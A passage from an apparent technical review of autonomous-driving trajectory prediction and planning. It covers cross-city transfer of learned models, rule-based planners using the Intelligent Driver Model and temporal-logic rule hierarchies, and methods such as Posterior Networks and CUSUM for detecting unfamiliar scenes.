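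They suggest that curves help most when the training data is noisier than the test data, and Argoverse 2 is noisier than Waymo. They also suspect that they made the Waymo task too easy. Waymo's team chose scenes in which something interesting happens after the first 1.1 seconds, so when the models get five seconds of past movement, the interesting part is often over before the forecast begins. Yao adds that all the models used training settings tuned for Argoverse 2. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

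Some of the surprise comes from how the researchers measured the loss. The Waymo test was easier, so models moving to it appeared to lose little. The error of the EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 rose by only 8% on Waymo, but it was 48% higher than that of the EP-Q trained there. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained EP-Q was only 24% worse than the local version. By this comparison, three of the four predictors, all but QCNet, transferred better from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. However, the local models on Argoverse 2 had less than half as much training data, which makes them easier to match.

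Researchers can also look for dataset-specific features inside a network. Cui and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the city from the internal activity of their vision-language planners with over 95% accuracy at every layer. A network can carry such information without using it, so they also paired similar scenes from two cities, replaced part of the network's activity in one scene with the corresponding activity from the other, and measured how far the planned path moved. In the earliest layers, replacing the image information moved the path more than replacing the text information did.

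The planners therefore respond to differences between the paired images. But the researchers matched the scenes on only three numbers, so the images could differ in ways that matter for driving. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it became more accurate.

### Estimating transfer from the recordings

If unfamiliar data causes much of the loss, comparing two datasets should help predict how well a model will transfer between them. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 datasets in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a network to compress each scene's map and past movements into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and to use it to reconstruct the past and forecast the future. They then summarised each dataset by the average and spread of its embeddings.

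The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one dataset's distribution approximates another's, and it depends on direction. The divergence was 358 when Waymo was used to approximate nuScenes and 36,602 when nuScenes was used to approximate Waymo. Waymo's scenes cover most of what appears in nuScenes, but the reverse is not true. This fits the earlier finding that predictors transfer much better from Waymo to nuScenes than the other way.

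Westny and colleagues then trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on all the others, giving 552 pairs. Ranking the pairs by divergence matched their ranking by forecast error with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Comparing average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

This correlation is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't establish a cause. The 24 datasets include pedestrians on pavements and cars on motorways, which are easier to tell apart than two American cities are to rank. The correlation is also with the error itself, not with the extra error compared with a local model. Fast traffic tends to produce larger errors in metres for any predictor, which may partly explain why speed alone predicts error fairly well. Because the embeddings describe the past and the map, two cities could have similar embeddings even if their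 drivers then behaved differently.

### Small errors that build up

A planner in closed loop has to continue from wherever its last decision put the car. Suppose that every half second its steering multiplies the car's sideways offset by a factor *k*, and it then adds 5 centimetres of new error. If *k* is 0.8, the steering removes a fifth of the existing offset each time, but if *k* is 1.2, the car is in a position where the steering adds a fifth.

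| Time | Offset when *k* = 0.8 | Offset when *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.09 m | 0.11 m |
| 2 s | 0.15 m | 0.27 m |
| 3 s | 0.18 m | 0.50 m |
| 4 s | 0.21 m | 0.82 m |
| 5 s | 0.22 m | 1.30 m |

With *k* = 0.8, the offset never exceeds 25 centimetres. With *k* = 1.2, a 1.9-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after about four seconds. An open-loop test would record the same 5-centimetre error at every step in both cases.

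In practice *k* isn't constant. A network may correct small offsets well, because human drivers constantly make small corrections, but fail further from the lane centre, where it has no examples. An unfamiliar city could increase the error added at each step or make the learned corrections less suitable.

Errors also compound in the city where a policy was trained, as with UrbanDriver in Las Vegas, so compounding is better understood as magnifying the other causes than as a separate effect of changing cities. In the simulated run with the Singapore policy, two cars had left the road by 6.1 seconds, and by the end three of the four had collided. The cars first went wrong because of their habit of keeping left, but one run is not enough to tell how much of what followed came from the policy's inability to recover. A more direct test would place a car half a metre off centre on similar roads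 in both cities and compare how often it returned to its lane.

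## Rule-based predictors and planners

Rule-based predictors and planners use formulas and written rules instead of training data, so they cannot apply patterns learned from driving in one city to another. The simplest assume that a road user will keep moving at the same speed, or that a driver will keep a safe gap. More elaborate ones generate many possible paths and compare them by the traffic rules each would break.

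### Constant velocity

A constant-velocity forecast extends a road user's current motion in a straight line. If a car has moved 1 metre in the last tenth of a second, the forecast puts it 10 metres ahead after one second and 60 metres ahead after six. The calculation needs only the last two positions. According to the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), such methods need no training and little computing power, but they don't account for the road or other road users.

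A constant velocity model can beat a neural network in an unfamiliar place. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pedestrians in four scenes and tested them in a fifth, repeating this until each scene had been the test. Over 4.8 seconds, constant velocity averaged an ADE of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for the best network that also made a single forecast. In a scene called Hotel, its error was 0.27 metres, while a basic recurrent network's was 2.91 metres. Most people in Hotel walked along a different axis from most people in the training scenes, and the networks had learned to predict movement along the training scenes' usual axis.

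Cars are harder to forecast by assuming constant velocity, because they brake, turn and pull away. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, compared constant velocity with a small recurrent network on six-second forecasts from Argoverse 2. Neither method used a map or the positions of other road users. Constant velocity had an average displacement error (ADE) of 4.40 metres, and the network had one of 3.11 metres. For pedestrians, constant velocity was more accurate than the network, possibly because vehicles dominated the network's training. The training and test recordings came from the same cities, so the experiment does not show which method would do better in a new city.

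The error of a constant-velocity predictor also depends on how engineers estimate the current speed. When Gadzhiev and Morochko used the average over the past five seconds instead of the latest speed, the error for vehicles rose from 4.65 to 8.35 metres. Two papers can therefore report very different results for "constant velocity" on similar data.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Constant velocity cannot forecast that a car will slow down as it approaches a queue. The Intelligent Driver Model can. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front:

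acceleration = *m* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*g*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and *m* the maximum acceleration. The last term slows the car when the actual gap, *g*, is small compared with the desired gap, *d*:

*d* = *g*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*mb*))

The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance *g*₀, a following time *T* multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δ*v*. The constant *b* is a comfortable braking rate.

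Suppose a driver wants to travel at 15 m/s but is doing 10 m/s, 30 metres behind another car. Let *m* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², *g*₀ = 2 metres and *T* = 1.5 seconds. If the car in front is also doing 10 m/s, the desired gap is 17 metres and the driver accelerates at about 0.5 m/s². If the car in front is stationary, the desired gap is 52 metres and the driver brakes at about 2.2 m/s².

Treiber and colleagues describe the Intelligent Driver Model as collision-free, but it represents only a single lane of traffic. Its formula has no term for steering, traffic lights or pedestrians, so a planner that uses it must get its steering from another source. The simple planner that outscored UrbanDriver steers along the lane's centre line. The stronger PDM-Closed planner builds on the same formula.

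### Writing traffic rules as formulas

Other rules need a more general language. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) write their rules in signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions on measurable quantities over time. A basic condition is an inequality, such as "speed is at most 15 m/s". Engineers combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and add timing with "always", "eventually" and "until". The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes work that translated parts of German law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, including following distances and limits on overtaking.

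Each formula also has a robustness value, which measures how well a path satisfies it. The value is positive if the path keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a basic inequality, robustness is the margin by which the path satisfies or violates it. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, while "eventually" takes the highest.

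If a car's planned speeds are 12, 14 and 16 m/s and the limit is 15 m/s, the margins are 3, 1 and −1. The robustness of "always stay within the limit" is the smallest margin, −1. A stop-sign rule combines several operators. It requires the car to eventually be both inside the stopping zone and stationary for one whole second. The planner finds the smallest margin in each one-second window, then takes the largest of these values.

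### Ranking paths by the rules they keep

Sometimes no path keeps every rule. Veer and colleagues therefore put the rules in order of importance, forming a rule hierarchy. With two rules, a path that keeps both has rank 1. A path that keeps only the more important rule has rank 2, one that keeps only the less important rule has rank 3, and one that breaks both has rank 4. For *n* rules the formula is:

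rank = 2ⁿ − Σ 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ step(ρᵢ)

The robustness of rule *i* is ρᵢ, and the step function equals 1 if ρᵢ is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses an equivalent score for a strictly ordered list of rules. Each broken rule adds 2ⁿ to the score, where *n* is the number of rules below it in the list, so the total is the rank minus one.

In simulation, Veer and colleagues gave the ego vehicle six rules, in this order of priority: avoid collisions, do not cross a solid line, do not cross a dashed line, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. When the vehicle came upon a stationary car too late to stop, it crossed the dashed line into a gap in the next lane. When another car occupied that gap, it crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When it was moving slowly enough to stop, it did so, breaking only the minimum-speed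 rule.

The decision to stop would be a poor one if a double-parked car blocked the whole lane. This hierarchy treats crossing the dashed line as worse than stopping, so the ego vehicle could wait there indefinitely. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks progress above lane keeping, so its planner drives around a broken-down vehicle and then returns to its lane.

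*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a more general structure, the rulebook, in which rules can share a priority or have no defined order between them, so engineers do not have to fix every priority in advance. Veer and colleagues point out that engineers can turn a rulebook into a strict order that suits local driving norms. Until they do, the planner may find several paths it cannot compare.

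### Turning ranks into a reward

Searching for the best rank directly could require a separate optimisation for every combination of kept and broken rules, or 64 of them for six rules. Veer and colleagues avoid this by giving each path a single number:

*R* = Σ [*a*ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/*n*]

Keeping a rule earns a fixed number of points, and each rule is worth *a* times as much as the one below it. The second term adds up to the average robustness, which separates paths of the same rank. With two rules and *a* = 3, keeping the first earns 9 points and keeping the second earns 3. Ignoring the small robustness terms, the rewards are:

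| Avoids collision | Keeps to speed limit | Rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 9 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| No | No | 4 | 0 |

Veer and colleagues prove that a better rank always gives a higher reward if *a* is greater than 2 and every robustness value lies between −*a*/2 and *a*/2.

The condition on *a* stops several minor rules from outweighing a major one. With three rules and *a* = 1.5, the top rule would be worth 3.375 points and the other two 3.75 together. A path that caused a collision but kept both minor rules could outscore one that avoided the collision but broke both. With *a* = 3, the figures are 27 and 12. In general, the rules below rule *k* are worth *a*(*a*ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(*a* − 1) in total. When *a* exceeds 2, this is at least *a* points less than rule *k* alone.

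If the limits on robustness hold, the average robustness of two paths can differ by at most *a*, which is too little to reverse that lead. In the published proof, the lead is strictly greater than *a*. This is wrong when the paths differ only on the last rule, because the lead is then exactly *a*. The theorem is still true, because the better path has the higher robustness on the rule that only it satisfies. The averages therefore differ by less than *a*, and the paths cannot tie.

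Raw robustness values can easily exceed the limits. Suppose one path overlaps another car by 10 centimetres while staying 15 m/s under the speed limit. With *a* = 3, its reward is 3 + (−0.1 + 15)/2 = 10.45. A path that misses the car by half a metre but exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 m/s gets only 9. Veer and colleagues prevent this by compressing every value into the range from −1 to 1 with a hyperbolic tangent.

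The planner first picks the best of 7,776 sequences of steering, acceleration and braking, then improves it through small adjustments. These adjustments require a reward that changes gradually, so the planner uses a steep S-shaped curve instead of the step function. The proof does not cover this version. Near the boundary between keeping and breaking a rule, a path gets about half the points whichever side it falls on. A path that barely avoids a collision but breaks the speed limit can therefore score lower than one that barely causes a collision but stays within the limit.

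Even with the exact step function, breaking the speed limit by 1 km/h incurs the same fixed penalty as breaking it by 30 km/h. The average robustness reflects the difference but weights every rule equally. Halder and colleagues also rank violations by severity, sorting the violations of each rule into bands. They compare paths by their band on the most important rule, then on the next, and encode the result as one whole number, where lower is better. In their example with the broken-down vehicle, the path that passes it and promptly returns to its lane scores 5, the path that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and the path that causes a collision scores 48.

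### Turning rewards into probabilities

A planner can take the path with the highest reward, but a predictor must allow for drivers who choose differently. Veer, Sharma and Pavone, in *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023), use a hierarchy of four rules to forecast other vehicles: avoid collisions, follow the lane's centre line, point along it, and obey the speed limit. They convert the reward *R*ₖ of each candidate path into a probability with a Boltzmann distribution:

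probability of path *k* = exp(*R*ₖ/ζ) / Σ exp(*R*ⱼ/ζ)

The constant ζ is called the temperature, and it reflects how closely the predictor expects drivers to follow the rules. Suppose that there is one candidate of each rank in the two-rule example. At temperature 3, dividing the rewards by 3 gives 4, 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 78.4 gives the probabilities in the middle column:

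| Rank | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Temperature 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The choice of candidate paths also affects the result. At temperature 3, for example, ten paths of rank 2 would together be more probable than a single path of rank 1.

With a longer list of rules, the same temperature affects the top and bottom rules very differently. With seven rules and *a* = 2.01, the top rule is worth about 133 points and the bottom one about 2. At temperature 3, breaking the bottom rule roughly halves a path's probability, while breaking the top rule reduces it almost to zero.

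### Planning in any mapped city

For the ego vehicle, Patrikar and colleagues use seven rules, from most to least important:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay within the drivable area.
3. Obey traffic lights.
4. Obey the speed limit.
5. Make forward progress.
6. Stay near the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with the planned route.

A rule-based planner can rank obeying traffic lights above making progress, and making progress above staying near the route. With this order, the ego vehicle waits at a red light but can steer around a double-parked car.

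The planner generates smooth curves from the car's current position to a range of possible future positions, then scores each curve against the rules. Every rule concerns distances, speeds or directions relative to the map and other road users, so the calculation is the same everywhere. In Singapore, the planner keeps the car on the left side of the road by following the lanes on the map, with no change to the software. Its average error against human driving was almost the same in Boston (1.04 metres) and Singapore (1.08 metres).

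In a new city, the planner still needs a correct map, rules that match local law, and a route. A missing kerb or a lane with the wrong direction on the map leads directly to a wrong plan. Engineers can write the rules by hand, for example on turning at a red light, or have a language model translate the traffic code. To find a route, Patrikar and colleagues choose the lane nearest to where the car should be a few seconds later and search backwards through the connecting lanes to its current position. The centre lines of those lanes form the route, which does not account for other traffic.

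### Where the rules fall short

The ego vehicle's route is known, but a predictor has to infer where other drivers are going. The predictor in *Multi-Predictor Fusion* assumes that each vehicle will follow the nearest lane that matches its position and heading. In one example, it forecast a right turn for a car that turned left.

Such mistakes are uncommon but large. On four-second forecasts from part of nuPlan, the rule-based predictor's average error over 20 forecasts per vehicle was 1.66 metres, compared with 2.38 metres for Trajectron++, a learned predictor from 2020. But for the best of the 20 forecasts, the rule-based predictor's final error was 2.12 metres, compared with 1.07 for Trajectron++. In the worst tenth of cases, it was 9.10 metres, compared with 4.45. Engineers could run the rules separately for every lane a car might take, but they would still need to estimate how likely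 each one was.

Rules can also be incomplete. None of the seven planning rules covers who goes first at a junction without traffic lights. Collision avoidance may keep the ego vehicle out of the way, but could also leave it waiting for a driver who is waiting for it. Engineers can add a rule without retraining anything, although Manas and Paschke (2025), in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, warn that planning time with formal rules can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Scoring a fixed set of paths avoids most of that growth, since twice as many rules require only about twice as much scoring, but the planner cannot choose a path outside the set.

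Human drivers break rules, so a predictor that ruled out violations would often be wrong. The hierarchy and the temperature allow for violations, but the probability of breaking a rule depends on its place in the hierarchy. The predictor treats a road where drivers routinely speed the same as one where they rarely do, unless engineers change its settings.

Patrikar and colleagues expected the rule-based planner to be safer than their learned one, but it had more collisions in Boston. They traced these collisions to the planner's assumption that other cars keep a constant velocity. If a car behind is doing 5 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels 24 metres in three seconds, 9 metres more than the planner predicts. In one such case, the ego vehicle planned to move forward too slowly and the car behind ran into it.

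The test probably exaggerated this danger, because the recorded cars could not brake for the ego vehicle as real drivers might. Controlling the surrounding cars with the Intelligent Driver Model would allow some braking and acceleration. A learned predictor could capture more of their behaviour, but the planner would then depend on training data again.

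## Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

A car that carries both a learned model and a rule-based one needs a signal for when to rely on the rules. Wang and colleagues propose a deployment cycle in which the system detects a shift in conditions, assesses its severity, and triggers a fallback if necessary. Forecast probabilities alone are a poor signal because they do not reflect how much relevant data the forecasts are based on. Researchers have looked for better signals in disagreement between networks, a scene's distance from the training data, and the forecast errors that accumulate as the car drives.

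### Disagreement between networks

To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting values. The networks give similar answers in familiar scenes, because they have all learned to fit scenes of that kind. Nothing in the training makes them agree elsewhere. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an oncoming driver will give way:

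| Scene | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The averages are the same, but only the second scene has high epistemic uncertainty.

The main drawback is that five networks need about five times the computing. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but still has to run it several times, with different parts switched off at random. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports times of 38.7 milliseconds for an ensemble, 29.4 for dropout and 5.1 for a monitor that needs only one run. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If the turning driver usually waits in the training recordings, all five may predict that the driver will wait,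 even in a city where drivers usually go.

### Distance and density

Another approach needs only one network, whose encoder compresses each scene into a list of numbers that serves as the scene's position in a feature space. Engineers can measure how far a new scene lies from the training scenes in that space, or estimate how densely the training scenes fill the area around it.

A normalizing flow is a network that estimates density. It starts with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and reshapes it through a chain of reversible steps. Where a step squeezes a region to half its width, the density there doubles, so the total always remains one. In one dimension the formula is:

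*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*f*(*x*)) × |*df*/*dx*|

Here *p*₀ is the bell curve, *f* maps a data point back to its position on that curve, and the last factor corrects for the stretching.

### Posterior Networks

A density has no natural scale for deciding how much to trust a forecast. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) converts density into pseudo-counts, which estimate how many training examples support each outcome. It is an evidential network, meaning that it outputs both evidence and probabilities in a single run.

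The encoder first turns the input into a short list of numbers, *z*. A separate normalizing flow for each outcome *c* then gives the density *p*(*z* | *c*) of that outcome's training examples at *z*. The network multiplies the density by *N*_c, the number of training examples with that outcome, and adds 1:

α_c = 1 + *N*_c × *p*(*z* | *c*)

The forecast probability of an outcome is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. The αs also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain those probabilities are. Large αs make the distribution narrow, and if every α is 1, all combinations of probabilities are equally likely.

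Suppose the training data contains 600 encounters in which the turning driver went and 400 in which the driver waited:

| Scene | Density for "goes" | Density for "waits" | Pseudo-counts | Probability of "goes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one-sided | 0.9 | 0.05 | 540 and 20 | 0.96 |
| Familiar, evenly split | 0.5 | 0.75 | 300 and 300 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.57 |

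The last two probabilities are similar, but one rests on 600 pseudo-counts and the other on less than one.

The flows limit the evidence because each density must total one over the whole feature space. The pseudo-counts for "goes" therefore always total 600. Training raises the density around the examples, leaving little for regions without any. Earlier evidential networks had no such limit and could assign high evidence anywhere, so their designers also trained them on examples of unfamiliar data, which Posterior Networks don't need.

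In one test, Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on tables of 49 measurements, left out two of the 11 classes, and measured how well each method separated the missing classes from the familiar ones. Their network scored 88.7 out of 100, an ensemble 50.6 and dropout 40.6. Without the flows, their network scored only 31.2, which is strong evidence that the budget matters.

A pseudo-count is not a literal count, because the evidence at one point can exceed the number of examples in the dataset. This can happen if the encoder packs the training examples into a tiny region, since only the total evidence is fixed.

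### Evidence for a forecast path

Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, applied this method to CoverNet, a predictor that chooses among a fixed set of paths, here 64. They split the encoder's output into three parts, one each for the road user's past movement, the map and the surrounding traffic. Each part produces its own pseudo-counts, and the predictor averages them. Engineers can therefore see whether, for example, the road user's speed or the road layout makes a scene unfamiliar.

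Two tests used the nuScenes dataset. In the first, the training data contained only road users moving at less than about 36 km/h, and the unfamiliar data contained faster ones. In the second, the training scenes came from Singapore and had no roundabouts or large streets, and the unfamiliar scenes came from Boston recordings whose descriptions mention a roundabout. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random familiar scene as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

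| Signal | Faster road users | Boston roundabout recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, three parts | 0.955 | 0.838 |
| Evidence, one undivided part | 0.919 | 0.756 |
| Agreement among ten networks | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| Highest forecast probability from the ten networks | 0.240 | 0.777 |

Evidence was the best signal in both tests and the only one that worked well in both. Its lead in Boston was smaller than the comparison of 0.838 with 0.553 suggests, because the ensemble's ordinary forecast probability reached 0.777 there. In the first test, that probability was worse than guessing because the ensemble gave higher probabilities to its forecasts for the faster road users. The Boston test changes both the driving side and the road layout, so it does not show whether a predictor trained in one American city would detect an unfamiliar roundabout in another.

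Averaging the three parts can hide a problem in one of them. If the map contributes no evidence but the other two parts contribute their usual amounts, the total falls by only a third. In one example, the evidence from surrounding traffic stayed high even though the road user was moving unusually fast, probably because heavy traffic was common in the training data.

When there is no evidence, only the 1 added to each path remains, so all 64 paths get a probability of 1/64. This correctly represents a predictor's ignorance, but it gives an improbable swerve the same probability as staying in lane. A planner cannot use these equal probabilities because, as Patrikar and colleagues point out, the vehicle has to pick a single plan.

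### Unfamiliar inputs with high density

Density is a useful signal only if unfamiliar scenes receive less of it, and sometimes they receive more. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow assigned higher density to the house numbers, which took an average of 2.39 bits per dimension to encode, than to new CIFAR-10 images, which took 3.46 (fewer bits mean higher density). Two other types of density model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

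One explanation is that the densest point of a distribution may not resemble a typical sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet almost every real sequence has around 60 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether the density is typical of the training data, and rejecting values that are too high as well as too low. This caught several of the difficult cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images receive higher density, and corrected the score for complexity. A similar bias in driving could make an empty street look familiar even when it is empty because police have just cleared it.

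These experiments measured density over whole images. Posterior Networks measure it over a short list of features that an encoder extracts for the task. Charpentier and colleagues tested them on the same pair of datasets, and their network scored 77.7 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, compared with 53.6 for dropout. However, measuring density this way makes the result depend on the encoder. If the encoder discards the detail that makes a street unusual, the network treats the scene as familiar and assigns it plenty of evidence. The budget cannot prevent this because it applies only after encoding.

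### Whether pseudo-counts measure epistemic uncertainty

By definition, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grows, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that it did in image networks. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) argues that evidential networks lack this property. In its experiments, their epistemic uncertainty hardly changed as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The paper extends the argument to the loss that Posterior Networks minimise in training.

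At first sight this is surprising, because their formula multiplies density by the number of examples. The problem is in the loss, which has two parts. One part rewards evidence for the outcomes that occurred, and the other, multiplied by a small weight *w*, penalises a very narrow Dirichlet distribution. If outcome *c* follows a certain scene with frequency η_c, the loss for that scene is lowest when:

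α_c = 1 + η_c/*w*

The frequencies add up to one, so the ideal total evidence is 1/*w*, whatever the size of the dataset. Charpentier and colleagues set *w* to 0.00001, which makes the ideal 100,000 pseudo-counts for a familiar scene. Training can approach this figure by making the encoder pack scenes more tightly or more loosely. The evidence for a familiar scene therefore depends partly on *w*, which engineers choose.

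*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It compares evidential networks with a reference distribution, which describes how much a model's forecast would vary if engineers retrained it on new data samples. The evidential networks did not reproduce that variation.

Defenders of the method mostly accept the theory and make a more modest claim. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, acknowledges proofs that minimising the basic loss concentrates all belief on a single point. This matches the formula above, where the ideal evidence becomes infinite as *w* approaches zero. The paper argues that penalising narrow distributions and stopping training early can together still produce a useful proxy for uncertainty.

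Other work modifies the training method. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network gets no training signal from examples to which it assigns zero evidence, so it cannot learn from the examples that would help it most. The paper's regularised versions address this fault, but even if a network learns from every example, its uncertainty estimates could still be too high or too low.

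If a driving system only needs to rank scenes by familiarity, the scale of the pseudo-counts may not matter. Itkina and Kochenderfer's AUROC results depend only on ranking, so they would hold even if every pseudo-count were a hundred times too high. The scale matters when engineers weigh the pseudo-counts against something else, such as a rule-based forecast. They then have to tune the weighting on real data, because the pseudo-counts don't provide it.

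### Detecting a change in forecast errors

A car can also check its forecasts against what road users go on to do. One bad forecast means little, but a run of them suggests that conditions have changed. Statisticians call the task of noticing this promptly quickest change detection. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a standard method, CUSUM, which keeps a running score *W*:

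*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + log[*g*(*e*ₜ)/*f*(*e*ₜ)])

Here *e*ₜ is the latest forecast error, *f* is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions, and *g* is the distribution after the change. Suppose large errors are three times as likely after the change, and small errors are half as likely. Each large error then adds 1.10 to the score, and each small one subtracts 0.69. With an alarm threshold of 7, seven large errors in a row raise the alarm, but two small errors cancel one large one.

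A higher threshold delays detection but makes false alarms rarer. In theory, the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. A threshold of 7 guarantees an average of at least 1,100 steps between false alarms. At two steps per second, that is about nine minutes, which is far too short for a robotaxi. Doubling the threshold extends the time to about a week of continuous driving and roughly doubles the delay. These figures assume that engineers know both distributions and that successive errors are independent.

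On ApolloScape, a dataset of Beijing traffic, CUSUM detected a change after 3 steps when it was given both distributions in full and after 8 when it was given only their means and variances. Two simpler statistical tests took 15 and 50 steps at the same false alarm rate.

Real errors are not independent. Guo and Su (2025) found that they alternate between a low-error mode and a high-error mode, even in familiar conditions. The high-error mode accounted for between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the dataset and the predictor. A detector with one threshold can therefore falsely report a change at a busy junction or react slowly on a quiet road. Their detector estimates the current mode and uses a separate threshold for each. On simulated sequences where the modes persist for a while, as they do in traffic, it cut the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps.

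Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, removed the need to know what errors look like after the change. Their newer detector compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from familiar driving, so it can respond when errors start to follow one another in a different pattern. They tested it on ApolloScape, on nuScenes and on NGSIM, which covers two American motorways. The first three rows give AUROC:

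| Detector | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CUSUM | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Separate modes (2025) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Pairs of errors (2026) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| False alarms when the 2026 detector catches 95% of changes | 24% | 31% | 39% |

The ranking is consistent, but the last row shows that even the best detector is far from practical use in dense traffic. False alarms are also a problem when changes are rare. In the 2025 tests with the predictor GRIP++, average precision was 0.11, so only about one in nine flagged moments was a real change.

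The researchers created unfamiliar scenes by slightly shifting recorded tracks to mislead the predictor. None of the experiments involved driving into a new city. In the 2026 paper, shifts averaging half a metre raised the ADE by 148%. These changes were sudden and harmful by design, whereas a new city may cause small errors in most scenes and large ones in a few.

Monitoring errors is also slow, because the full error of a six-second nuScenes forecast can't be measured until six seconds later, and the detection delay adds to that. By then, a car turning left in Boston would have completed the turn or collided with something. Checking only the first second of each forecast would be faster but would miss errors that develop later.

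### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong forecasts

A forecast can be right in an unfamiliar scene. A predictor trained in Boston may never have seen a particular kind of Singapore street, yet a car driving steadily along it is easy to forecast. Falling back on rules there would not improve the forecast and might make it worse. A wrong forecast in a scene that looks familiar is more dangerous. This can happen at a junction with its own order of precedence, as in Pittsburgh. A density-based signal there indicates plenty of evidence, and the problem shows up only in the forecast errors.

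Itkina and Kochenderfer detected unfamiliar scenes more reliably than incorrect forecasts. Their evidence separated Singapore scenes from Boston ones with an AUROC of 0.838. The evidence for the chosen path separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.707 in Boston and only 0.575 in Singapore, little better than guessing. They report that scores on this second task generally did not reflect how well a method detected unfamiliar scenes.

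In *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Li and Wang (2023) train a predictor in two stages and add a module that estimates, while the car is driving, how well the predictor is performing. This could distinguish an odd but easy street from a difficult one before errors appear. But the module is also learned, so its estimates may become unreliable in a new city too. Engineers could test this by holding out a whole city from training and checking whether the estimated errors there rise along with the real ones.

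## Evidential mixing of learned and rule-based plans

When the training data provides no evidence about a scene, Itkina and Kochenderfer's predictor gives every path the same probability, which doesn't help a planner. Patrikar and colleagues' RuleFuser starts instead from the probabilities of a rule-based planner. The more evidence there is, the more the learned network's probabilities override the rule-based ones.

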